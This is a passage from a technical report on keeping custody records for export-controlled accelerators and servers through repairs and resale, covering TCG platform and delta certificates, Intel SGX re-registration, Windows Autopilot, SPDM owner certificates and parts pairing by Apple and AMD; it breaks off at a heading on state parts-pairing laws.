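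An outsider can still check an OpenTitan chip's current owner certificate. It contains a public key that the chip generated, not the company's name, although a company can have its own certificate authority endorse that key. OpenTitan also expects companies to keep a registry that matches creator identities to owner identities. In OpenTitan's example of an unlock, the owner's registry receives the chip's identifier and arranges the signature, so it could easily log the date and the buyer. A regulator could require such a log, but like a voucher registry, it would depend on honest entries.

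In both designs, the identity the maker gives the chip is the most dependable basis for a custody record. OpenTitan's creator identity normally survives every transfer, so a registry could use it to connect C's entry to D's. Caliptra's device identity should survive too, because the transfer commands burn only the fuses that count ownership changes. However, CHIPS Alliance doesn't explicitly guarantee this in its transfer documentation.

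## Platform certificates: recording a replaced server component

A root-of-trust chip like OpenTitan identifies only itself, so its keys don't change when a technician swaps the GPU next to it. A platform certificate is a signed list of the components in one machine, bound to that machine's root of trust. After a repair, someone can issue a delta certificate, a signed record of the components added, removed or changed since an earlier certificate. For a server with eight accelerators, the platform and delta certificates together come close to a repair log that a remote checker could verify.

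The Trusted Computing Group developed the format and published version 2.1 of its profile in January 2026. The format's original purpose was to protect deliveries. *Supply Chain Assurance Using TCG Technology* (Schiffman and Wiseman, 2024) describes aims that include detecting counterfeit and substituted parts and relying less on physically tracking devices through the supply chain.

### What changed between versions 1.1 and 2.1

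| | Version 1.1 (2020) | Version 2.1 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Root of trust | TPM | TPM, DICE or others, and possibly more than one |
| Form | Attribute certificate | Attribute certificate or key certificate |
| Types | Base and delta | Base, delta and "rebase" |
| Component entries | A fixed set of fields | Flexible "traits", each with a category |

The Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE) gives a device a cryptographic identity with very little hardware. Now that the profile includes DICE, an accelerator module without a TPM could have its own platform certificate.

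A key certificate contains a public key, whereas an attribute certificate contains only facts about the holder of a key certified elsewhere. The Trusted Computing Group recommends the attribute form when the facts and the key have different lifetimes. This is true of a server, because its parts list changes with every repair but its TPM's endorsement key should not.

The US National Security Agency (NSA) publishes paccor, a free program that creates these certificates. NSA's *Profile Matrix* lists the rebase type for version 2.1 without explaining it. The name suggests a new, complete list that replaces a base certificate and its deltas. This would be convenient after many repairs, but anyone keeping a custody record would have to save the older certificates, as with FDO vouchers.

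Paccor can also convert component data between versions, though NSA's *Which Spec Version?* warns that some version 2 data has no exact older equivalent. Servers that left the factory before version 2.0 appeared in July 2024, including many H100 machines, would have older certificates, if any. The detailed rules below therefore come from version 1.1, and version 2.1 may have changed some of them.

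### Binding the list to one machine

Version 1.1 of the Trusted Computing Group's *TCG Platform Certificate Profile* (2020) requires a platform certificate to identify the endorsement key certificates of the TPM inside the computer. The TPM's maker vouches for the endorsement key, and the server's maker vouches that this TPM is in this server. An issuer should sign the platform certificate only once it is satisfied that the TPM is in the server.

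Copying the certificate to another server doesn't work, because that server's TPM doesn't hold the right endorsement key and would fail credential activation.

The certificate must also include the server's manufacturer, model and version. The server's serial number is optional unless a company wants to set up machines remotely. In that case, the company knows the serial numbers of the servers it bought and uses the certificates to find which TPM belongs to each one. The resulting table of serial numbers and TPMs is the kind that the inspectors in the Supermicro case would have needed, although it doesn't cover the servers' GPUs.

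### The component list

The parts list is optional too. If the issuer includes one, version 1.1 sets out these fields for each component:

| Field | Status | Use for an accelerator module |
|---|---|---|
| Class, manufacturer and model | Required | Shows what kind of part it is |
| Serial number | Optional | Distinguishes it from identical modules |
| Revision | Optional | Records the version of the part |
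| Field-replaceable | Optional | Shows whether a technician can swap it on site |
| Network address | Optional | Mainly useful for network cards |
| Reference to the part's own platform certificate | Optional | Lets a checker go beyond the reported serial number |
| Added, modified or removed | Delta certificates only | Records a repair |

The optional serial number is the most important field for custody. Without it, a server with eight modules of the same model would have eight identical entries, and the list would still match if someone replaced all eight with others of that model. The sample that accompanies NSA's tutorial *Full platform with traits* includes a serial number for an ASUS laptop but not for either of its two listed components. The sample is only a demonstration, but an export regulator would have to insist on serial numbers for accelerators.

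A checker must also read the same number the issuer recorded. If the factory recorded an H100's printed serial number and the owner's software reads its separate unique identifier, an unchanged server fails the comparison. The Trusted Computing Group addresses this with component class registries, which the checker can use to find out how the issuer collected the information. Storage devices and PCIe, the connection most expansion cards use, have separate registries.

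Besides the list of parts, version 1.1 has an optional list of "platform properties", which the issuer can fill with anything it thinks the reader will want. A workshop could use it to record a repair order number, the reason for a repair or the destination of the old part. Few automatic checkers could interpret these entries unless the industry agreed on names for them.

### Signers, expiry and revocation

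The server's manufacturer normally signs the first certificate. Integrators and resellers that modify the server afterwards can sign deltas. Under version 2.1, any entity can issue a platform certificate, and the checker decides which issuers to trust. A bank might accept certificates only from its server's manufacturer, while a second-hand dealer might also accept certificates from several workshops.

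The Trusted Computing Group doesn't expect a platform certificate to expire during the normal life of the machine, but the issuer has to estimate that life in advance. NSA's sample command creates a certificate that lasts six years. If an owner sold a server five years into such a certificate, the buyer would have one year left. Recording a repair in a delta certificate can't extend this period, because the delta must have the same end date as the certificate it amends.

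An issuer may revoke a certificate if someone compromises its signing authority, or if the TPM, its endorsement key or the endorsement key's certificate is replaced. An ordinary component change calls for a delta certificate instead. Version 1.1 does not list theft or scrapping as reasons for revocation, and the field that specifies where to look up revocations is optional.

### How a delta amends the list

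Each delta refers to the certificate immediately before it, which can be the base certificate or an earlier delta. It repeats the server's manufacturer, model, version and serial number, which must match those in the preceding certificate. It lists only the changed components and marks each one as added, modified or removed. A firmware update that changes a part's revision would be a modification, while a replacement with a different serial number is most clearly recorded as one removal and one addition.

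To check a repaired server, a verifier can proceed as follows:

1. It confirms that the server's TPM holds the endorsement key identified in the base certificate.
2. It follows the references back from the newest delta to the base, checking every signature, date and revocation status. It also decides whether it trusts each signer.
3. It starts with the base list and applies the deltas in the order in which their issuers created them.
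4. It collects an inventory from the live machine and compares it with the result.

For each delta, step 3 amounts to:

new list = old list − removed components + added components, with any modified entries updated

The order in which the verifier applies the deltas matters. Suppose one delta records that module G9 replaced G5, and a second records that G5 was put back after a repair. The verifier should end up expecting G5, but if it applied the second delta first, it would expect G9.

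### Example: one failed module out of eight

Company C buys a server with eight accelerator modules, G1 to G8, and the manufacturer issues a platform certificate that includes their serial numbers. Two years later, G5 fails. A workshop replaces it with G9 and signs a delta certificate recording the replacement.

| Part | Base certificate | Delta | Expected now | Live machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
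| TPM (the binding) | T1 | No change | T1 | T1 answers the challenge |
| Main board | M1 | Not listed | M1 | M1 |
| GPU baseboard | B1 | Not listed | B1 | B1 |
| Unaffected modules | G1 to G4, G6 to G8 | Not listed | G1 to G4, G6 to G8 | G1 to G4, G6 to G8 |
| Failed module | G5 | G5 removed | None | Absent |
| Replacement | None | G9 added | G9 | G9 |

The server passes. Without the delta, the verifier would report G5 missing and G9 unexpected. If someone had also secretly replaced G2 with another module, G12, the verifier would use the delta to accept G9 but report G2 missing and G12 unexpected. Checking only the chassis number would not reveal either replacement.

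The delta is a signed statement that G9 replaced G5 in this server. It doesn't show who had G9 before, or whether G5 went to a recycler, a warranty depot or a broker. To track the modules, a registry would have to index certificates by component as well as by server. Its operator could then look up G9 in the manufacturer's sales file and check that no other server's current list includes it. If G5 turned up in another server, the operator could link the two entries and ask what had happened in between.

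A launderer could exploit the same process. If a workshop fits a diverted module and signs an accurate delta, the module appears in the record of a lawfully owned server. Only a check of the module's earlier history would expose the diversion, so a regulator should treat each "added" entry as a new claim to investigate.

### When the root of trust leaves with the board

Replacing G5 left the certificate's link to the TPM intact. But if the main board fails and the TPM is soldered to it, replacing the board also removes the TPM, and the old certificate no longer describes the server. The server then can't pass step 1, even if all eight modules are in place with their keys unchanged.

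A delta cannot repair this. Version 1.1 allows one only if nobody has altered or replaced the TPM, including its endorsement keys and their certificates. The profile specifically warns against running TPM2_ChangeEPS, the command that replaces the endorsement seed, because this breaks the link between the base certificate and the TPM. (A delta's issuer may add further endorsement keys and certificates, provided the existing ones stay valid.)

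| Repair | TPM binding | Certificate needed under version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Replace one accelerator module | Intact | Delta |
| Replace the GPU baseboard and move the modules across | Intact | Delta |
| Replace the main board and move a plug-in TPM across | Intact | Delta, if the maker's claims about the machine still hold |
| Replace a main board with a soldered TPM | Broken | New platform certificate |

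The third repair requires judgement, because a delta must not invalidate the manufacturer's claims about the "trusted building block" or make the server fail the technical specification that the manufacturer built it to. The trusted building block includes the first startup code and its connection to the main board. A workshop fitting an identical board from the same manufacturer could reasonably conclude that the repair meets both conditions, but with a board from another source, it might not have enough information to decide.

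After the fourth repair, a new base certificate starts a new record. Version 1.1 has a field that links a delta to its predecessor, but base certificates have no equivalent field. The chassis serial number could connect the old and new records if both certificates include it, but a number on a label is easy to copy. The GPU keys are better evidence. If all eight GPU modules sign a fresh challenge and a registry already lists them together in the old server, the new board is very probably in the same machine. A fraudster would need all eight modules to fake this result.

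The old board is also a risk. Its TPM still works unless the fault affected it, and its certificate may remain valid for years. Someone could repair the board, build a server around it and configure eight other modules to report the serial numbers G1 to G8. This server would pass a check of the TPM binding and reported serial numbers. To prevent this, the workshop has to tell the issuer that the board has left service, and the issuer has to revoke its certificate.

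### The NIST demonstration

Platform certificates have worked in a laboratory on ordinary computers. *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices* (Diamond, Grayson and colleagues, 2022) describes a prototype that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) built with nine partners. It was meant to show how an organisation could verify that a new computer's parts were genuine and that nobody had tampered with them.

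The first phase covered laptops, and the second added servers and storage. The partners supplied these machines and tools:

| Partner | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Dell | A Precision 3530 laptop, a PowerEdge R650 server and tools to verify components |
| HP Inc. | Two EliteBook 840 G7 laptops and security software |
| Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) | A ProLiant DL360 Gen10 server and a platform certificate checker |
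| Intel | An HP EliteBook and a Lenovo ThinkPad T480, with its Transparent Supply Chain tools |
| Seagate | Three 18-terabyte hard drives, an enclosure and interfaces for authenticating drives and their firmware |
| NSA | HIRS, software for checking a machine's integrity at startup and in use |
| Eclypsium, IBM and Archer | Device scanning, security monitoring and management software |

The demonstration had three parts. First, manufacturers created signed descriptions of their devices and bound each one to the device's hardware root of trust. Second, the buyer checked who had signed the description and whether it was authentic, then compared the listed attributes with the machine before giving it to a user. The prototype also included software to detect corrupted startup firmware. Third, the organisation repeated the checks while the machines were in use.

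For machines already in use, Diamond and colleagues connected the checks to a security monitoring system, so that an unauthorised component swap or firmware change would raise an alert. Their illustrations show how an alert is handled, from the dashboard to remediation. The diagrams of this procedure show only laptops, whereas those for accepting a new machine also include Dell, HPE and Intel servers. The evidence is therefore better for checking a server on delivery than for managing its repairs.

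The operator also can't tell from an alert whether a change was legitimate. If a technician has replaced a failed drive, somebody must connect the alert to the repair order and update the list of expected components. In a large accelerator fleet, with hundreds of repairs a year, operators might start routinely dismissing alerts unless delta certificates arrived promptly.

NIST presented the system as a prototype. Some of its software was proof-of-concept code that nobody had yet commercialised, and NIST warned adopters to expect gaps. The equipment list includes no accelerators, so the project didn't test a server with eight expensive, nearly identical modules that might each be replaced separately.

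### What Dell, HPE and Intel offer

All three companies have products based on this idea. For Dell's Secured Component Verification for PCs, the factory collects data about the components, then creates and signs a platform certificate. Dell stores the certificate on the computer's drive or in Dell's cloud, and the customer checks the delivered machine against it. A version for PowerEdge servers serves the same purpose.

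HPE issues platform certificates for ProLiant servers from Gen10 onwards. Its open-source Platform Certificate Verification Tool compares the server's current hardware with the certificate and checks the server's IDevID. The tool can start from a disk image without a network connection, so an inspector could use it in a warehouse or a closed data centre. Intel's Transparent Supply Chain also relies on TPMs and platform certificates, and customers use it to check machines as they deploy them.

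The manufacturers' summaries, which Schiffman and Wiseman reproduce, cover delivery and deployment but not field repairs. A certificate that reflects only the factory configuration is out of date once a technician fits a new part. HPE's tool would presumably report G9 as a mismatch unless the owner had a new certificate or a delta that the tool could use. Buyers who expect to resell their servers should ask the manufacturer who will issue these documents, and for how long.

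In January 2026 the Trusted Computing Group published a specification that may make platform certificates more common. It sets requirements for how suppliers of business PCs and servers should provide the certificates and signed lists of expected firmware measurements. These are meant to help customers detect changes made in transit and trace approved customisations, including those made by resellers. The specification doesn't define the software that performs the checks, so two customers could still reach different conclusions about the same repaired server.

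### Independent workshops

An independent workshop can produce a correctly formed delta certificate with free software and its own signing key, but the certificate is useful only if the buyer's verifier trusts that key. Version 1.1 lets "any authorized entity" that modifies a machine issue deltas. Version 2.1 uses broader wording but still lets the verifier decide whom to trust.

If buyers trust only the manufacturer, even a competent independent repair lowers a server's resale value, but if they trust every workshop, a smuggler can open one and be trusted too. An owner can also sign for its own repairs, since Diamond and colleagues include IT departments among those that might create the descriptions. That works within the owner's company, but a second-hand buyer would be relying on the seller's word.

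The most practical compromise is probably a public list of accredited workshops. A workshop would have to prove its identity, keep repair orders and accept inspections, and could lose its accreditation for signing false delta certificates. The certificate format wouldn't need to change, because verifiers already choose which signers to trust. Somebody would still have to run the list, and a manufacturer that also sells repairs has an interest in keeping competitors off it.

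### Missing deltas

A delta refers to the certificate before it, but that earlier certificate can't list deltas issued later. A buyer who receives only the base certificate therefore can't tell from it whether anyone has repaired the server since. FDO has a similar weakness, because a voucher still passes verification after its last entries are removed.

Comparing platform certificates with the live machine gives some protection against withheld deltas. If C withholds the delta for G9, the buyer will notice the unexpected module. The comparison fails when later work restores the original parts. C could remove all eight modules, use them elsewhere for six months and put them back before the sale, and the server would match its base certificate just as if it had never been opened.

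Two workshops could also issue deltas that refer to the same base certificate, perhaps because C forgot to give the second workshop the first one's delta. Both signatures would be valid, but the verifier would have two conflicting histories. A registry could prevent this by recording the latest certificate for each server and rejecting a delta that refers to an older one.

### Serial numbers and component certificates

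The signature on a platform certificate protects the component list from alteration, but it does not ensure that a component reports its identity correctly. If a module merely reports its serial number, altered firmware could report a different one, or altered software on the server could change the number before it reaches the verifier. The verifier could then mistake a diverted module for G5. Version 1.1 describes the component details as properties "that are not security related", so they are a poor basis for deciding whether an export-controlled GPU has gone missing.

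Components can have their own certificates. Version 1.1 lets an entry refer to the component's platform certificate, which can in turn refer to certificates for its subcomponents. A verifier can follow these references from the server to a module and its parts. If the module also has a private key, the verifier can send it a fresh challenge to sign, and a module with a false serial number will fail this check.

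This should be feasible for accelerators like the H100, which already has an identity key and a certificate from NVIDIA. NVIDIA or the server maker would still have to link that key to the component entry, either with a platform certificate for the module or with a separate table. Older parts without keys would still be identified by their reported numbers.

Component certificates prevent impersonation but, like attestation in general, they don't prove that a module came from a lawful source. They also don't help if G5 is too badly damaged to sign anything, because the chip then can't confirm the workshop's account of the removal.

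## Registering a repaired machine again: Intel processors, Windows Autopilot and component certificates

A delta certificate records what changed in a repair, but remote services may not accept the repaired machine until it is re-enrolled, meaning it gets new credentials or a new registration. Intel re-enrolls servers with several processors, Microsoft re-enrolls company computers, and owners can re-enroll individual components through the SPDM protocol. These methods require different evidence, so each would catch different frauds.

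### Shared keys on Intel servers

Intel's server processors can protect a customer's data from whoever runs the server. Software Guard Extensions (SGX) protects part of a program, and Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) protects a whole virtual machine. Customers use attestation to check the protection before they send data.

In a single-processor server, the SGX attestation credentials come from a key in the processor's own fuses, so a replacement processor brings a new identity, much as it does with a firmware TPM. Several processors in one server need keys in common. Intel describes how SGX creates them in *Remote Attestation for Multi-Package Platforms*, and its registration service has terms for both SGX and TDX:

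1. When the server first starts, its firmware finds no stored platform keys. The processors' microcode, their built-in low-level software, generates random keys for all of them to share.
2. Each processor encrypts a copy with its own hardware key. The firmware saves these encrypted copies, known as key blobs, in flash memory.
3. The microcode produces a platform manifest, which describes the processors and carries a signature from each one. It also contains the platform keys, encrypted so that only the registration service can read them.
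4. Software sends the manifest to the service, which looks up each processor in a database of the registration certificates Intel has issued. It rejects the manifest if a certificate is missing or revoked, a signature is wrong, or the processors are incompatible.
5. If everything passes, the service records the platform and can certify the key that vouches for its attestations.

A server that fails step 4 can still run SGX but cannot attest to it remotely. Once registered, a server reuses the saved keys each time it starts and contacts Intel again only for certain changes, such as a security update that needs new keys. None of the checks concerns who owns the server or where it is.

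### Adding, replacing and removing a processor

Intel uses one procedure, Add Package, for both adding and replacing processors. Adding a processor leaves all the original ones in place, whereas replacing one removes it along with its hardware key. The platform keys survive either change if at least one original processor remains to share them.

Suppose company C's server has processors P1 and P2. P2 fails, and a workshop replaces it with P3:

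1. The firmware finds no key blob for P3, turns SGX off and writes a request that identifies P3.
2. Software sends the request to the registration service. The service checks that the server is registered, that P3 has a valid certificate and that P3 is compatible with the server.
3. The service returns a signed membership certificate containing P3's public key.
4. The server restarts. The microcode uses the public key to check a signature from P3, then shares the platform keys with it.

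The service doesn't check a signature on the request in step 2, because the firmware that writes the request can't access P3's private key. P3 proves its identity only in step 4, inside the server. The request therefore shows that someone asked to add P3, but not that P3 joined the server. A custody record would need further confirmation after the restart.

| Event | Platform keys | What the owner has to do |
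|---|---|---|
| Remove a processor, or move processors between sockets | Kept | Nothing |
| Add a processor, or replace one of several | Kept | Get a membership certificate and restart |
| Replace every processor | Lost | Register a new platform |
| Replace the main board without saving the key blobs | Lost | Register a new platform |
| Reset SGX to its factory state | Lost | Register a new platform |

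When a server loses its platform keys, it can no longer produce attestations that match its old certificates, and data that SGX programs encrypted for the old platform becomes unreadable. The processors keep their hardware keys, so they can form a new platform with new shared keys.

Intel considers this useful for recycling servers. C can reset SGX before a sale and D can register the same processors afterwards, and neither needs the other's permission. Intel could in principle link the two registrations, because the same processors signed both manifests. However, the registration service receives no message when someone removes a processor from a server, for example if C took out a working P2 and sold it.

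Servers without internet access can pass a new manifest to Intel through a proxy, but Add Package needs a reply from Intel before SGX will work again. Intel's retrieval tool for these servers doesn't support Add Package. An operator may find it easier to reset the server and register it as new, even though this breaks the link with the old platform.

### A motherboard registered to another company

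Windows Autopilot is a Microsoft service that sets up company computers. When someone first starts or resets a computer that a company has registered, it shows that company's sign-in page and then downloads the company's settings. Microsoft recognises the computer by its hardware hash, a coded record of hardware details such as serial numbers.

A new motherboard changes the hash. Dell's *Solving the Autopilot Motherboard Repair Challenge* attributes this partly to the new Windows licence key that the board receives during the repair. In Microsoft Q&A's *Autopilot Motherboard Replacement Procedure* (2023), a member of Microsoft's external staff agreed with another contributor that the old hash is no longer valid after the replacement.

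Microsoft advises deregistering the computer before replacing the motherboard, according to a user who quoted its guidance in a 2021 reply to RonaldvdMeer's thread *Autopilot and Replaced motherboard* (2019). After the repair, according to Dell's *Windows Autopilot*, the customer's IT department collects the new hash, uploads it to Intune (Microsoft's device management service), waits for confirmation and restarts the computer. Dell also recommends suspending disk encryption before the repair so that the computer doesn't require a recovery key.

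Much of this used to be automatic. Dell supported automatic re-enrollment from November 2022 if the computer had recent enough software and nobody reset Windows during or after the repair. The software company Patch My PC reports in *Autopilot motherboard replacements deregistration procedure* that Autopilot no longer updates a changed hash by itself. If setup fails because the hash doesn't match, an administrator has to deregister the computer and register it again.

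Suppose company C sends a laptop for repair and forgets to deregister it. The workshop gives C a new board, repairs the old one and later fits it in a laptop belonging to company D. When D sets up the laptop, it shows C's sign-in page. *Steps / Guides before repair for device registered with Windows Autopilot*, from the rugged computer maker Getac, describes this as a fairly widespread problem and attributes it to the old registration staying with the board.

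D has several possible ways to get the board released:

- C's administrators can deregister it, if D can find them and they are willing to help.
- Dell's support staff have a portal for cases where Dell replaced the motherboard under warranty, according to Dell's *Replacement Hardware Bound to Windows Autopilot*. They check that the computer's service tag belongs to the customer, who gives them the motherboard's serial number but doesn't have to provide separate proof of ownership.
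- D can ask Microsoft for help through Intune. Getac recommends this because, it says, manufacturers cannot deregister boards.

Getac's statement conflicts with Dell's, possibly because Dell has access that Getac lacks. Going through Microsoft can be slow. On a Microsoft (2023) event page, one customer complained that each support case for a replaced board took between one and four weeks. This is a single account, but such delays would be hard to manage for a company that repairs hundreds of laptops a year.

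The old registration also makes a stolen laptop less useful, even before anyone reports the theft. But the evidence for a new registration is weak. An administrator uploads a hash, and Dell's instructions don't include a challenge for the computer to sign. Microsoft relies on the administrator's word that the hash came from a particular repaired machine.

### Owner certificates on individual components

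Intel's platform keys and Autopilot's hardware hash identify whole machines. The Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), from the industry standards group DMTF, works with individual components such as network cards and drives. A server's management controller can use SPDM to identify a component and collect its measurements.

A component can have up to eight certificate slots, numbered 0 to 7, for each signing algorithm, as DMTF's *SPDM 1.4 Features Overview* (2025) explains. Slot 0 normally contains the maker's certificates. According to DMTF's *SPDM Specification*, an operator should load certificates into this slot only in a trusted environment, such as a secure factory. Owners can fill the other slots in a data centre, over a protected connection.

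Suppose a workshop repairs the power circuit on accelerator module G5 without touching the die, so G5's key survives, and C then sells the module to D. If G5 supports the necessary SPDM commands, D can get a certificate-signing request from it, which contains the public key and a signature made with the matching private key. D's certificate authority signs a certificate for that key, and D loads the certificate into an empty slot on G5. D can then check G5 with the same root certificate that it uses for the rest of its equipment.

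The signature on the basic request proves that someone holds the private key, but not that the key is inside G5. Malicious software on the server could get D to issue a certificate for its own key. Under a draft specification from the Open Compute Project, the component therefore puts the request in a second signed message, the envelope. The envelope contains a fresh random number from D and is signed with an attestation key that the maker's certificates cover.

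CHIPS Alliance's *In-field Provisioning and Management of SPDM Certificate Slots* shows how this would work with Caliptra, its root-of-trust block:

1. D checks the component against the maker's certificates in slot 0.
2. D asks for an envelope-signed request for the component's local key and supplies a random number.
3. D checks the envelope and issues a certificate.
4. D proves that it has permission to use the owner's slot, slot 2, and loads the certificate there.
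5. D reads the certificate back and uses it for later attestations.

Step 4 needs permission because an attacker could otherwise install a false certificate or rewrite the slot until its flash memory wore out. CHIPS Alliance considered having owners load their certificates in a secure room and then lock the device, but rejected this partly because each legitimate transfer would then need a special way to unlock it.

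### Certificates that outlast a sale

C may have left its own certificate on G5. Under SPDM, erasing a slot removes the certificate but not the key, so G5 could still authenticate as part of C's fleet if someone kept a copy of the certificate. C should revoke the certificate when it sells the module, as it should for a TPM's attestation key.

An owner can also certify a key that depends on the firmware or the owner's settings. The certificate stops matching when those inputs change, but matches again if somebody restores them. The Open Compute Project's draft warns that this is not revocation, so C still has to revoke the certificate to invalidate it permanently.

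An owner might overwrite the maker's certificates if a component has little storage, but the component then cannot return securely to its original state in the field. Its maker, or whoever first set it up, has to restore the certificates, according to the Open Compute Project's *Attestation of System Components v1.1* (2023). A second-hand buyer could therefore receive a genuine module that they cannot easily verify. Caliptra avoids the problem by making slot 0 read-only.

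Owner certificates also weaken a maker's power to revoke. They are meant to let an operator keep trusting its existing devices if someone compromises the maker's certificate authority. But an operator that checks only its own certificates would miss a maker's decision to revoke a diverted GPU. An export regulator would therefore want operators to keep checking the maker's certificates as well.

### Support in accelerators

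Support for owner certificates in current accelerators is unconfirmed. The Open Compute Project's 2023 requirements include both the signing request and the command for loading a certificate, but a particular GPU may not implement them. Neither command is among the SPDM 1.1 commands that NVIDIA (2025) lists for its network devices. This doesn't establish that NVIDIA's GPUs lack support, or even that all its network cards do, since customers can load their own certificate chains on the ConnectX-9.

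The envelope-signed request is newer still. In August 2026, CHIPS Alliance (2026) said that the request used vendor-defined messages and would probably join the main standard in SPDM 1.5. It also said that projects such as Caliptra were "expected to adopt" the request. A buyer who plans to re-enroll used accelerators should ask the maker which commands work on the exact model and firmware version, and whether owners can use them without the maker's help.

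### What each authority checks

| Request | Old key | Maker's key in the part | Purchase records | Administrator's word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel registers a new platform | No | Yes | No | No |
| Intel approves an added or replacement processor | Yes, inside the server | Yes | No | No |
| Microsoft registers a new hardware hash | No | No | No | Yes |
| Dell helps release a replaced motherboard | No | No | Yes | Yes, for the board's serial number |
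| An owner certifies a component's surviving key | Yes | Yes, with the signed envelope | Only if the owner adds this check | Yes |

Suppose a workshop replaces a failed module in C's server with G9, a genuine accelerator that someone diverted two years earlier. A check of the maker's key would expose a counterfeit but accept G9, unless the maker had learned of the diversion and revoked G9's certificate. Intel's service makes this check for processors and refuses to register a platform that includes a revoked one.

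Checking for an old key would reveal whether someone had secretly swapped one of the server's other modules, because the substitute couldn't sign with the original's key. The check can't help with G9, because G9 is a declared replacement that was never in the server before.

Purchase records offer the best chance of catching G9 if nobody has revoked its certificate. If the maker's file shows that the maker sold G9 to a different customer, and nobody has reported a resale, the authority can refuse to enrol the module until C explains how the workshop got it. The authority should look up G9 by its key, not its label. This check would also stop legitimately resold modules whose sellers never reported the sale. It would miss a diverted module if the buyer in the file was false from the start, as in the Hsu case, and the smuggler also reported a plausible resale.

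An administrator's assurance adds little if the administrator knowingly bought a diverted module. It helps more against outsiders, because a thief would need an accomplice in a company that can enrol machines.

Autopilot's unwanted registrations persist because a registration holds a device until someone releases it. The same rule could serve as another check on accelerators. A stolen GPU would then fail re-enrollment even if its owner hadn't yet noticed the theft, whereas a revocation list would accept it until someone reported a problem. Honest buyers would sometimes wait weeks for a release, as Autopilot customers have. A seller working with smugglers could still release a GPU to them, but the authority would have a record of who had approved it.

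## Parts pairing and right-to-repair laws

Parts pairing can restrict the use of a single component, much as an Autopilot registration restricts a whole computer until somebody releases it. The maker uses software to tie the component to one device, so a replacement works fully only with the maker's approval. In an accelerator server, pairing could prevent a workshop from fitting a diverted module without the maker's knowledge, but it could also stop an honest workshop from fitting a lawful one. Oregon, Colorado and Washington have restricted parts pairing.

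### How Apple pairs a replacement part

Apple stores calibration data for each genuine iPhone part on its servers when the part is made, according to Apple's *About iPhone Parts and Service History*. After a repair, a program called Repair Assistant retrieves this data. Apple's *Use Repair Assistant to finish an iPhone or iPad repair* describes the process, which runs roughly as follows:

1. The repairer fits the part. On the iPhone 15 and later, it can be a used part from another phone of the same model.
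2. The repairer connects the phone to Wi-Fi, charges it above 20 per cent and installs the latest version of iOS.
3. In the phone's settings, the repairer opens Parts & Service History and chooses "Restart & Finish Repair".
4. Repair Assistant installs the calibration data, unless the part is still locked to somebody else's account.
5. The phone lists the part as genuine or used. If it cannot verify the part, it lists it as unknown.

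Repairers used to need Apple's staff to pair a replacement part. According to Elizabeth Chamberlain of iFixit, a company that campaigns for easier repair, customers who bought parts from Apple had to finish the repair by chat or phone and supply the phone's identifying number and their invoice number (quoted in PhoneArena, 2024). On an iPhone 15, half a dozen components lost some of their functions if the repairer skipped this step.

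The effect of an unfinished repair now depends on the part and the model:

| Situation | Effect |
|---|---|
| Face ID or Touch ID part without calibration | The owner cannot use it to unlock the phone, pay or sign in to apps |
| Unfinished repair on an iPhone 18 Pro model | The camera does not work until the owner finishes the repair or restores the phone |
| Unfinished repair on other models | The phone works, but the part may perform less well |
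| Part locked to another account | Apple won't service the part under warranty or accept the phone for trade-in |

According to Apple's *About genuine iPhone displays*, the "unknown" label can mean that a display isn't genuine, doesn't work properly, or is genuine but hasn't been linked to the phone, so a buyer can't tell from the label whether the part is counterfeit or the repair is unfinished.

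Apple's repair history is also incomplete, because a phone shows only the latest service for a part that has been serviced more than once. When it announced changes to its repair process, Apple (2024) argued that a phone's second and third owners should have its full part and repair histories. A custody record would have to keep the earlier entries too.

### Activation Lock on components

Activation Lock prevents anyone but the owner from reactivating a lost or stolen iPhone. Thieves could still dismantle the phone and sell the parts, so in 2024 Apple used iOS 18 to extend the lock to components. If a phone under repair detects that a supported part came from a phone with Activation Lock or Lost Mode turned on, Apple restricts the part's calibration.

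Testers found that releasing a part requires the Apple Account password from the phone it came from, according to PhoneArena's *The iOS 18 update enables Activation Lock for iPhone repair parts*. An owner who plans to sell a phone for parts should be able to avoid this by removing the phone from their account first. Apple's *How to remove Activation Lock* explains how to do so online without having the phone, and lets an owner with proof of purchase ask for help. Those instructions are for whole phones and date from 2022, before Apple locked individual parts.

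It was unclear at first how much the lock would restrict the use of stolen parts. Shortly before the release, Android Authority reported a claim that users could cancel the password request and keep using the phone, with the part listed as unknown. The site could not confirm whether features such as Face ID would still work. Apple's current instructions suggest that the lock makes many stolen parts less valuable but not useless.

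The phone that supplied the part doesn't have to be present or working, so Apple presumably looks up the phone's lock status on a server. An accelerator maker could likewise check whether the owner of a burned-out server had released the modules salvaged from it.

The lock can also hinder legitimate repairs. A recycler may receive phones whose owners forgot their passwords or never removed their accounts. On the day of the release, heise online's *Individual part lock against theft* pointed out that hobbyists could no longer use every part.

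### AMD processors locked to one vendor

AMD's Platform Secure Boot can permanently lock a server processor to one vendor. A security processor inside the chip checks who signed the startup firmware. When a server vendor turns on the lock, the chip burns fuses that tie it to that vendor's signing key, and then starts only with firmware the vendor has signed. Nobody can restore the fuses, whereas an owner can replace the keys in OpenTitan and Caliptra.

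The hardware site ServeTheHome reported on the lock in 2020 after reviewing a Dell PowerEdge C6525 server, whose AMD EPYC processors would work only in Dell systems. It later confirmed that Lenovo used the lock too. Its article *Lenovo is Using AMD PSB to Vendor Lock AMD CPUs* describes a reader who bought several Lenovo workstations and then found that their processors were locked to Lenovo machines. Lenovo also brought the lock to desktop computers.

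ServeTheHome's *Lenovo Vendor Locking Ryzen-based Systems with AMD PSB* warns that a second-hand buyer can't identify a locked processor by looking at it. The processor may have no defect and still fail to start on the buyer's board. These reports establish that the problem exists, but not how many processors buyers have returned or thrown away because of it.

Dell told ServeTheHome that the lock protects against advanced persistent threats, in this case attackers who hide in a system's firmware for a long time. ServeTheHome agreed that servers need better security but objected that the lock shortens hardware's useful life. The Tom's Hardware article *Lenovo Using PSB on Threadripper and EPYC Systems To Reduce CPU Tampering* adds that a thief would struggle to use a stolen processor in another maker's machine.

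A lock like this would do very little to prevent diversion, because it ties a processor to a vendor and records nothing about the owner. A thief could sell a Dell-locked processor to somebody with a compatible Dell server, and the lock would not affect a smuggler who ships complete servers, as in the Supermicro case. It most hinders people who reuse parts from dismantled servers, including honest refurbishers.

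### Three state laws on parts pairing

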